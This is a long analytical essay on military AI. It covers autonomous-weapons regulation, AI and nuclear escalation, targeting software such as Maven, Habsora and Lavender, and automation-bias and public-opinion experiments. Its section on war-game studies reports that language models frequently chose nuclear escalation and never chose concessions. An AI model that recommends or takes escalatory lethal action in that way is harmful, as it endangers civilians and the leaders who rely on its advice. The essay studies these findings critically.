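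Renic and Schwarz also do not claim that all war is wrong. They value the law of war and want the people who use force to understand what they are doing and be able to stop. Someone could accept their whole argument and conclude that armed forces need stricter human control. The antimilitarist conclusion also requires showing that rules about control help to keep wars going.

### A rule that saves lives in a war that goes on

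People who work with governments answer that wars will continue for the foreseeable future whether or not anyone regulates the weapons. A limit on how long a munition may search protects the civilians beneath it now, even if the war is unjust. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) argues for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly or that nobody can use with meaningful human control. It defends this position against the humanitarian case for autonomy, so regulation has critics who favour autonomous weapons as well as critics who object to war itself.

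Barack Obama's account of the drone programme shows why this dispute is hard to settle. He said in 2020 that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose substantial reforms. Someone who favours regulation can say that the reforms probably prevented some deaths, while an antimilitarist can say that they made a programme of killing respectable enough to continue. Both may be right, and to weigh the two effects we would have to know how many strikes the United States would have carried out without the reforms, and whether public opposition would then have ended the programme.

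The reply seems persuasive for weapons that states already have and will use anyway. It is weaker where a government needs public approval to buy or use a weapon, because a promise of human control may win that approval. But opposing war and demanding human control are easier to combine than the argument implies. WILPF belongs to Stop Killer Robots, and a campaigner can demand a limit on killing without approving of the killing it still allows.

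The antimilitarists are right that a rule about targeting does not cover the decision to go to war. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties fight, while the UN Charter forbids states from using force in the first place, with a few exceptions such as self-defence.

### Four ways to start a war

Peace researchers began by asking what causes wars, and the claim closest to that concern is that military AI makes wars easier to start or harder to stop. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce 13 articles on AI and the decision to go to war, and they see two ways AI could affect that decision. A machine might start the fighting itself, for instance if two countries' autonomous underwater vehicles clash or software retaliates automatically against a cyberattack. Or leaders might decide with the help of software that predicts what an enemy will do.

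Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", but they also say their proposal "remains speculative". The second description fits their evidence better. An American consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested software that predicts attacks, and intelligence agencies already use AI to analyse what they collect. They infer the rest of their case from the spread of AI in other fields, rivalry between states, and the business interests of technology companies that now sell to armed forces.

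There are four main mechanisms by which AI might make war more likely, and real events provide some evidence for each of them.

Leaders who risk few of their own soldiers may face less opposition to using force. Obama's remark is direct testimony that drones made killing easier to order. But people flew those drones, and the strikes belonged to a campaign that had already begun. The claim that AI would reduce this opposition further, or lead a government to start a new war, is an inference. A strike that risks few soldiers might also sometimes replace an invasion.

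Air-defence crews have had to decide in seconds, as an operator near Tehran did in 2020 when he shot down an airliner. The claim that AI will also shorten decision time for heads of government is an inference. Software that analyses a threat faster could instead give a leader more time to think, unless her advisers treat the speed as a reason to act sooner or she fears that the enemy will act sooner.

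The Soviet alarm that Petrov doubted in 1983 was a false warning of nuclear attack, but the system that raised it was not AI in the modern sense. AI might filter out such errors or produce new ones, especially if an enemy feeds it misleading data. Any claim about either effect in a real nuclear crisis is still an inference.

Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI report highlights growing nuclear threat as modernisation accelerates* quotes Matt Korda of SIPRI as saying that strikes on nuclear-related military sites and disinformation from third parties risked turning the short 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan into a nuclear crisis. He doesn't attribute that risk to AI. Autonomous vehicles could add to it, because a government that sees one cross a boundary can't easily tell whether its rival ordered the move or the software made it unprompted, though this too is an inference.

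### Escalation to nuclear weapons

In a 2025 SIPRI paper, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examine how military AI could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one. They use the usual three categories of escalation. Escalation is deliberate if a state intends it, inadvertent if a state crosses its rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental if it results from a mistake or an unauthorised act.

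Their main point is that AI can affect nuclear risk even if nobody connects it to nuclear weapons. Conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. A state might use AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a satellite system, meaning only to hinder its enemy's conventional operations. If the enemy's nuclear forces rely on the same system, the enemy may think that someone is disabling its deterrent and respond accordingly, causing inadvertent escalation.

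Chernavskikh and Palayer add two risks. An opaque recommendation from a decision support system may bias a leader towards acting. Autonomy may also help a state find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. For example, if autonomous vessels could track missile submarines reliably, the submarines' owner might doubt that it could retaliate after an attack, which would give it a reason to fire first in a crisis.

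These arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely any of the outcomes is, and it describes the subject as relatively underexplored. It leaves open whether AI creates new risks or mostly worsens old ones. SIPRI put the same question to diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, at a two-day workshop using three scenarios. Such a workshop can show which dangers specialists take seriously, but their agreement would not be evidence of how a government under attack behaves.

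Governments have responded mainly by promising to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Chernavskikh and Palayer counted explicit promises from just over half of the nuclear-armed states. By August 2026 other researchers counted promises from seven of the nine, all except Israel and North Korea, though they included promises made "in some form". SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus on what human control of nuclear weapons means or how to put it into practice.

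The promises also cover only part of the problem. Erskine and Miller point out that AI may still be an important input when a person makes the final decision. A president might keep sole authority to launch while software writes the threat assessment, ranks the options and predicts the enemy's reply. She would be in the loop in much the same sense as the analyst who receives a daily list of names.

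### Language models in nuclear crises

To test what advice a leader might get from large language models, researchers have begun having the models play war games. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models in that study escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Two studies from 2026 used newer models.

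Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, publicly announced an intention, and privately chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

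At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the accident rule raised to all-out war. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

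GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games. The samples are small, at eight out of eight appearances and one out of six, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story. Every game had a winner, which may have led the models to treat any concession as defeat, and no people played the same game for comparison.

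In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models many separate questions instead of running long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack.

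Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 and 23 per cent of a model's answers. This combined share also varied by country, averaging 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of the difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the combined share significantly for only three models, by about eight percentage points at most.

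A rate of nuclear use under 2 per cent seems to contradict Payne's 95 per cent, and GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

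1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

or nearly half. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games themselves, in which rivals provoke each other and a cautious player can lose. A model that looks restrained in a single answer may therefore be much less so over a long crisis.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who consulted such a model once could not tell that it might recommend the opposite if asked again.

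The benchmark also has limits. Its fixed options leave out private messages, consultation with allies and requests for more information, which a sensible adviser might suggest first. Its prompts are all in English, yet Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. Three of the authors work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the other four at Scale AI, which also offers a language model for American military users.

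Neither study shows how people would use a model's advice, because Payne's models commanded countries themselves and the benchmark's recommendations went to nobody. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) states that its primary aim isn't to claim that models mirror human decision-makers or states, and the same caution applies here. In a real crisis, officials might ignore a reckless recommendation, or a frightened leader might follow it because it supported what she already wanted to do. Jensen and colleagues suggest collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios and studying whether the models' tendencies change the decisions people make with them. A direct test would give officials the same simulated crisis with and without a model's advice and compare how often they choose force.

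## How far armed forces have adopted autonomy and AI

Payne's games put language models in command of imaginary countries. Several of the six views depend on how much real armed forces leave to software, which is harder to find out. Bode and Watts believe that crews have already lost much of their control, especially in air defence. Arkin wrote about robots that engineers had not yet built, and the campaigners who asked for a "pre-emptive" ban in the 2010s also assumed that the weapons lay mostly in the future. If that is right, a ban would make states give up only the option of having them, but if armed forces already depend on such weapons, it would force them to withdraw equipment and perhaps leave ships and tanks undefended.

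### The SIPRI count of 2017

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) recorded 381 military systems, mostly from a dozen arms-producing countries. Of these, 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed. Boulanin and Verbruggen could not tell whether the remaining 11 were armed.

The dataset records which functions each system could perform by itself, grouped into mobility, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other systems, and monitoring its own condition. It does not classify whole systems as "autonomous", a word that engineers and lawyers use in different ways. Unarmed robots are included because someone might arm them later. Guided munitions, including cruise missiles and sensor-fused rounds like the SMArt 155, are excluded because cataloguing them would have required a separate study. The dataset also excludes loitering munitions that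 fly for half an hour or less.

Boulanin and Verbruggen took their information from trade guides, newspapers, company websites and YouTube videos. They looked for three independent sources on each system, often failed to find them, and graded the reliability of what they had.

Autonomy was most common in mobility. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct some of their own movement, though this often meant following a list of coordinates a person had entered. Software helped with targeting in 154 systems.

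| Role of the targeting software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Advises a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Advises a person, but may also be able to attack by itself | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets from a surveillance system, nearly always unarmed | 24 |

Leaving out the surveillance systems, 130 remain. Between 38 and 62 per cent of these could attack without approval, depending on how many of the 31 doubtful systems could do so. Specialists worked for a year and couldn't narrow the range further.

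Most of the 49 were defensive. At least 89 countries owned air defences with an automatic or semi-automatic mode. Boulanin and Verbruggen also found 17 models of active protection system, which fires at rockets approaching a tank. The fastest react in under a thousandth of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve the shot, so the crew can only switch the system off. Loitering munitions were the only offensive weapons known to find and attack targets by themselves, and only four operational models, all Israeli, could do so. The United States, Britain and Germany had cancelled similar projects, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of controversy. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it couldn't control at all times.

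In 2017, a ban on every autonomous weapon system (AWS) would therefore have affected weapons already held by about half the world's countries, but a ban on AWS that target people would have been mainly preventive. The only weapons in the dataset with software for detecting people were three models of robotic sentry gun, and that software could recognise only that the target was human.

### What those rules would miss today

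Project Maven, the American programme that now dominates discussion of targeting software, began in April 2017, the month SIPRI closed its dataset. Maven's first task was to label objects in drone footage. SIPRI's dataset counted unmanned systems, so it largely omitted AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) like Maven, which run at headquarters.

The technology has also changed since 2017. Most target recognition then compared sensor data with stored signatures, as it had since the 1970s, and did badly in poor weather or against a cluttered background. Machine learning for this purpose was still experimental. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reported more producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe, in a field that the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel had led. The campaign wants a treaty and so has a reason to stress this trend,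 but the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued a year later also suggest it.

The half-hour rule would now exclude many of the small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine. Counting vehicles would also miss AI added through upgrades. Goussac and Boulanin explain that AI is usually a component rather than a separate item, and that an army may acquire it through new software for a vehicle it bought years ago.

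### Drone attacks and autonomy

The best-known recent figures are for drone strikes. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) reports, using data from ACLED, an organisation that records violent events around the world, that recorded drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025. In 2025, 57 per cent of them were in Ukraine. Over the whole period, 565 armed groups carried out at least one strike.

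This is good evidence that drones have spread very quickly, but a drone that a pilot steers by video from launch to impact is not autonomous. The figures also count events, each of which may involve many drones. About 24,000 of the events (57 per cent of 42,000) were in Ukraine, yet Ukraine's defence minister said in December 2025 that one procurement agency alone had supplied 2.4 million first-person-view drones in a year. That is about a hundred drones for every recorded event in the country, not counting Russian drones.

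In its press release *Record conflicts drive peace to historic low as AI warfare surges* (2026), the Institute for Economics & Peace says that machines now make lethal decisions in combat too quickly for people to check, and that this has never happened before. The drone figures do not support this claim. The practice is also decades old, since the oldest active protection system in SIPRI's dataset entered service in 1978. It may well be new for weapons that attack people and vehicles, but the claim needs evidence about those weapons in particular.

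The institute's chart of "target-to-fire" times has a similar fault, because its entries measure different things. The times fall from a day for a Cold War cruise missile to five seconds for a Russian drone. The day is for planning a mission, whereas the five seconds cover only the drone's final choice of target and leave out the planning that its mission also needs. Another entry is the time an Israeli officer reportedly spent reviewing a name.

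### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The main reason to put autonomy on a small drone is to let it finish its dive when jamming cuts the pilot's video link. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that several Ukrainian systems now use onboard AI for this. One of them, the Saker Scout, can reportedly recognise 64 categories of Russian equipment and strike after losing its radio link or satellite navigation. The armed forces approved it in September 2023, which means units may use it but doesn't show how many do. The description also covers both software that keeps tracking a tank the pilot has picked out and software that finds a tank no person has seen, and only the second makes the drone an AWS.

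The Russian V2U is a stronger candidate. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined captured examples and said that the munition carries a commercial Nvidia computer, finds and selects its own targets, and has no link to an operator in flight. The agency estimated 30 to 50 V2U flights a day in mid-2025. Wreckage is better evidence than a brochure, because a missing radio is hard to explain if an operator controls the drone. But the agency belongs to one side in the war, and the institute writes only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous combat drone. Reports that seven V2Us broke off a mission in May 2025 and together attacked a column of vehicles and civilians are weaker evidence still, because people on the ground cannot tell why drones act as they do.

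If the estimate is right, 50 flights a day would come to about 18,000 a year. That is under 1 per cent of the number of drones the Ukrainian agency supplied in a year, so even on the most alarming reading, people would still pilot nearly all the drones. But 18,000 flights by weapons that choose their own targets would be far more than anything SIPRI found in 2017.

### Maven becomes a formal programme

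The evidence is much stronger for targeting software, at least in the United States. The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies, combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on one map. In a public demonstration in March 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, showed how users plan an attack with it. A user clicks on an object to register it as a detection and sends it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or weapon to use, and the user picks one and passes it on for execution.

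On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record". According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), this gives it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. The change was due by the end of September, a deadline that Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University calls aggressive in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). An agency that analyses satellite imagery has run a separate programme of record, confusingly also called Maven, since 2023.

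*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every American combatant command was already using Maven by the time of Feinberg's order. These commands run military operations in a region or a field such as transport. The ceiling on Palantir's contract had risen from $480 million in May 2024 to about $1.3 billion a year later. In October 2026 the Marine Corps gave all its commands access to Maven (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

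It is harder to say how much Maven is used for targeting. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that Maven has more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, which implies about 5,000 then. But Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. The two sources may define a user differently. Marines also file routine situation reports in Maven, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) mentions supply chains and budgets among its uses, so many users may not use it for targeting at all.

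Officials told Terrill that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. The head of the imagery agency has said that it can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Neither figure measures how many targets the software was the first to find. Planners had presumably listed many Iranian bases and missile sites long before the war, and officials could say they had used Maven for each strike even if it only displayed those known targets on a new map. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that AI is not running the war, although people who watch the demonstration conclude that it is.

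Palantir says that people select and approve the targets, which would make Maven an AI-DSS. The same former official thinks that once Maven is a permanent programme, the Pentagon could in theory run its targeting from the platform itself, instead of having people review the targets that the software suggests. A ban on AWS would not affect Maven as Palantir describes it, but would become relevant if the Pentagon took that step.

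### Language models inside planning tools

Maven also uses a language model, Anthropic's Claude, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The report says this could complicate matters because the Pentagon has declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over safety restrictions. The Pentagon also offers its staff models from Google, OpenAI and xAI through a separate portal, GenAI.mil.

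So language models are certainly present, but their role is mostly unclear. Officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, a task that would suit such a model. Summarising reports is very different from recommending a strike, though a summary that leaves out a doubt can influence the recommendation. The Institute for Economics & Peace also writes that American research programmes run thousands of simulated campaigns and suggest options to commanders. These programmes come from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology, so they are weak evidence that commanders plan real operations this way.

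### Israel, Russia, China and smaller states

The best evidence of Israel's use of military AI comes from its own officers. Former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said in 2023 that the Habsora system had produced 100 new targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, and a military spokesperson has confirmed that the army uses automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Journalists at +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that another system, Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army plainly adopted the software, but how far officers checked these nominations and what happened to civilians are separate questions.

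Russia had produced eight types of automatic air defence by 2017, second only to the United States, which had produced 11, and had used active protection systems in combat. It may also have gone furthest in offensive autonomy with the V2U.

We know much less about China. Boulanin and Verbruggen listed it among the users of active protection systems, but SIPRI lacked the data even to rank Chinese arms companies by sales. The Institute for Economics & Peace names China among seven countries that since 2021 have tested swarm-capable drones or used them in limited combat, but doesn't specify which country did which. With so little published, we can't tell whether China's armed forces have adopted a great deal of autonomy and AI or very little.

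Smaller states mostly buy what others develop, though by 2017 Iran, Poland and Turkey were developing their own loitering munitions. Israel has exported the Harpy and similar munitions to many countries, and NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to deal with this trade as well as the American and Chinese programmes, which attract most of the attention.

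### One weapon, several modes

In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Israeli Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including a bus carrying volunteers. The Harop can find and attack radars by itself, or an operator can watch its video and call off the dive until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used it with an operator. A count of attacks by autonomous weapons would therefore include these six only if it classified weapons by what they can do rather than by how the crew used them.

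The number of weapons counted as autonomous could also change with the definition, even if armies' arsenals stayed the same. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that states in the Geneva talks can't agree whether an autonomous weapon system must identify, select and engage targets, or only select and engage them. India, Japan and Singapore want all three because they fear that a shorter definition would cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain think that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

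Manufacturers may overstate a weapon's autonomy to sell it, for instance by calling a drone autonomous when it only follows coordinates. But they have a reason to emphasize the operator's role when they talk to export authorities or campaigners.

Armed forces know the settings but rarely disclose them. DefenseScoop asked all 11 American combatant commands about the move to the new Maven programme. Most had no comment or referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could exploit knowing when a munition stops accepting its operator's commands. But the totals for a past year would reveal much less.

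### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In 2021, a panel of experts monitoring UN sanctions on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and loitering munitions in 2020 to pursue Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel called one of these weapons, the Turkish Kargu-2, a lethal autonomous weapon system and wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to the operator. Some newspapers said that an autonomous weapon had hunted people for the first time.

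The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, since tracing arms deliveries was part of the panel's job. It also gives some reason to believe that the munition could attack without a link to its operator, but it doesn't establish that it did. Suppose a Kargu-2 hit one of Haftar's lorries. The operator may have steered it all the way. He may instead have marked the lorry on his screen and let the software finish the dive after the signal failed, or sent the munition towards the road to attack whatever fitted its target profile. All three are compatible with a weapon programmed to work without a connection, and all three would leave the same wreck.

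The mission settings, the munition's log, its video or an account from the crew could distinguish between these possibilities. The panel published none of these, and it didn't identify a strike in which the software had chosen the target, or anyone who died in one, so the third possibility remains open. A careful catalogue should list the Kargu-2 in Libya as a reported capability in a war zone and should not record an autonomous attack.

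### Records that would settle it

Suppose that a force launches 10,000 drones in a year, 4,000 of them with terminal guidance. In 1,000 flights the link fails and the software completes the attack, and in 50 of those it attacks a target that no person had chosen. Depending on the definition, 40 per cent, 10 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the force's drones could accurately be described as "autonomous". Only the last figure measures how often drones attacked targets that no person had chosen.

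To calculate it, the force would have to record a few facts for every launch, including those that ended without a strike:

- the mode at launch, and any later change;
- the area, time limit and target profile;
- the moment of last contact with the operator;
- whether a person had chosen that particular target, and when;
- what the weapon hit, as far as anyone could establish.

For software such as Maven or Habsora, the equivalent record would show how many targets the software nominated, how many of them people rejected, and how long people spent on each. It should also mark which targets were already on a list before the software nominated them, so that they aren't counted as new finds.

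Much of this data probably exists already, because engineers need similar records to find faults. A force could publish yearly totals after a delay and let an independent auditor compare them with a sample of the original logs. If a state refuses to publish, its captured munitions offer a partial check, provided their memory survives the crash. Even a complete log would show only that someone pressed the button to approve an attack, not whether they had real grounds to approve it.

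## What experiments show about trust, bias and public opinion

Experimenters can test whether people who review a machine's output notice its mistakes, because the experimenters know the right answers and can plant mistakes. So far they have mostly tested students and members of the public, not people who review targets for a living. Other experimenters ask which weapons the public would accept, which matters partly because opponents of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) cite public hostility as a reason to ban them.

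### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. An analyst makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a lorry. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a danger because the software raised no alarm.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject a machine's advice even though the evidence favours it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes as an example. According to the paper, the crew dismissed a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. The same person can follow some bad advice and ignore some good advice, so training that reduces one fault won't necessarily reduce the other.

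### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In the largest experiment on automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to sort pictures of aircraft (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024).

1. Respondents practised on five pictures with no time limit. They had to decide from the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, and learned at once whether they were right.
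2. They then judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. Something partly hid the aircraft, and in the last five rounds it completely hid one of the features they needed.
3. After most answers they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.
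4. Respondents could then keep their answer or change it.

They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a quiz and questions about programming, use of AI products and what they had heard about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

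But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. When people who had done badly during practice changed their answers, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Knowing about AI seems to have helped people judge when to follow its advice.

The average respondent also got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, when guessing would have produced 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for the fairly junior personnel who do such work, but an air-defence crew that scored 53 per cent in training would presumably not be allowed to operate a launcher.

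### The same pictures at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice answers right, while the comparison group got 52 per cent right.

The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the picture against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for a cadet and 18 per cent for a member of the public. (The paper's other rates, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of all the rounds, including those in which the advice was right.) The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in it. Cadets were also nearly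 twice as likely to change an answer for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas this made little difference in the public sample.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they follow bad advice. I​t is doubtful that the figure shows this. They say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals look too large for that. In the public sample, about 45 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so the number of easier rounds with AI advice should be roughly

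702 people × 5 rounds × 0.45 ≈ 1,580

and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include every such round, whether or not the machine disagreed. If so, many of the "rejections" came from people who had been right from the start and had nothing to change. The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, because anyone who changed a right answer to a wrong one had certainly made a mistake.

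West Point trains its cadets to work with AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain the cadets' better results, though they leave the cause open. The academy also selects its students, and these cadets volunteered. All were at an American institution and 72 per cent were men, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was 43 per cent male. The public also answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI that sounds confident when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that recognising a wing takes no knowledge of technology, but the date could still affect how people react to the words "AI algorithm".

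Paul Lushenko has surveyed American cadets and military personnel about AI, in one case with Robert Sparrow. Kahn and colleagues summarize this work as showing that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". That caution is encouraging, but an officer can hold such opinions and still approve whatever appears on her screen. Kahn and colleagues describe their own study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They recommend repeating it with sergeants and mid-career officers, who are the most likely to review targets and are still largely untested.

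The cadets' result supports the view of Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI, among others, that human control can work, and it counts against the claim that people who review a machine's output always approve it without scrutiny. But the result comes from rounds in which respondents had their own evidence. Kahn and colleagues left the rounds that completely hid a feature out of the comparison because respondents often had no way to check the advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was in much the same position as the respondents in those excluded rounds. The experiment is compatible with Bode and Watts's view that control fails when the operator can't check the system's choice against anything else.

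### What ten pictures leave out

The most important difference between the experiment and real work is probably how often the advice was wrong. It was wrong about half the time in the experiment, and armed forces would be unlikely to keep software that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If targeting software is wrong once in 50 nominations and an analyst reviews 20 per shift, about two-thirds of her shifts will contain no mistakes (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). After a few weeks she may stop looking for them, a habit that people can't develop in the experiment's ten rounds.

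The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey, so fatigue had little effect. They had to answer quickly, but no superior officer was waiting for their answers. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures which tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants could do harm even if no individual is biased. An experiment on people working alone can't detect this kind of harm.

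The cadets also had nothing at stake in their answers, since they earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing, whether or not they were right. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose. But an officer who fears blame might also prefer to agree with the machine so that she can say she followed it.

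The design tests only errors of commission, since respondents never had to notice something the adviser had missed. It also doesn't test moral judgement. Respondents judged matters of fact, such as whether a wing tapers, whereas Vallor worries about officers who no longer see why a funeral is a reason to wait. The cadets' results are encouraging for those who, like the researchers at PRIO, believe in military education, but they don't show whether years of reviewing nominations would weaken its effect.

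### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Polls regularly find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. Ipsos, polling several countries for Human Rights Watch, found about 61 per cent opposed. In its 2020 survey, 66 per cent of opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, 53 per cent that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent that they might malfunction. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found a similar dislike across nine studies, which also covered driving, law and medicine. They attribute it partly to the belief that machines lack a complete mind.

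People who tell a survey that they oppose autonomous weapons may object to the autonomy or to weapons in general. Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) points out that someone who is against all weapons will also be against these. In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka therefore asked respondents to choose only whether the weapon would be autonomous. The 999 American respondents read about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force's commander has decided to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and respondents said whether they would prefer him to use a drone with a remote pilot or one that chooses its own target.

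The researchers told some groups how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in earlier operations. The table shows how the answers changed. The first percentage comes from the study. The others are approximate because they are calculated from its odds ratios. For example, 7 per cent is equivalent to odds of 7 to 93, or 0.075. Multiplying that by the reported ratio of 2.01 gives odds of 0.151, or about 13 per cent.

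| What respondents read about the risk of hitting civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk is the same for both drones | about 13% |
| The risk is modestly higher with the piloted drone | about 61% |
| The risk is much higher with the piloted drone | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. Much of the initial hostility seems to rest on a belief that autonomous drones are riskier. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to guess the risk, they said on average about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But respondents who thought the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer a pilot, so fear of mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

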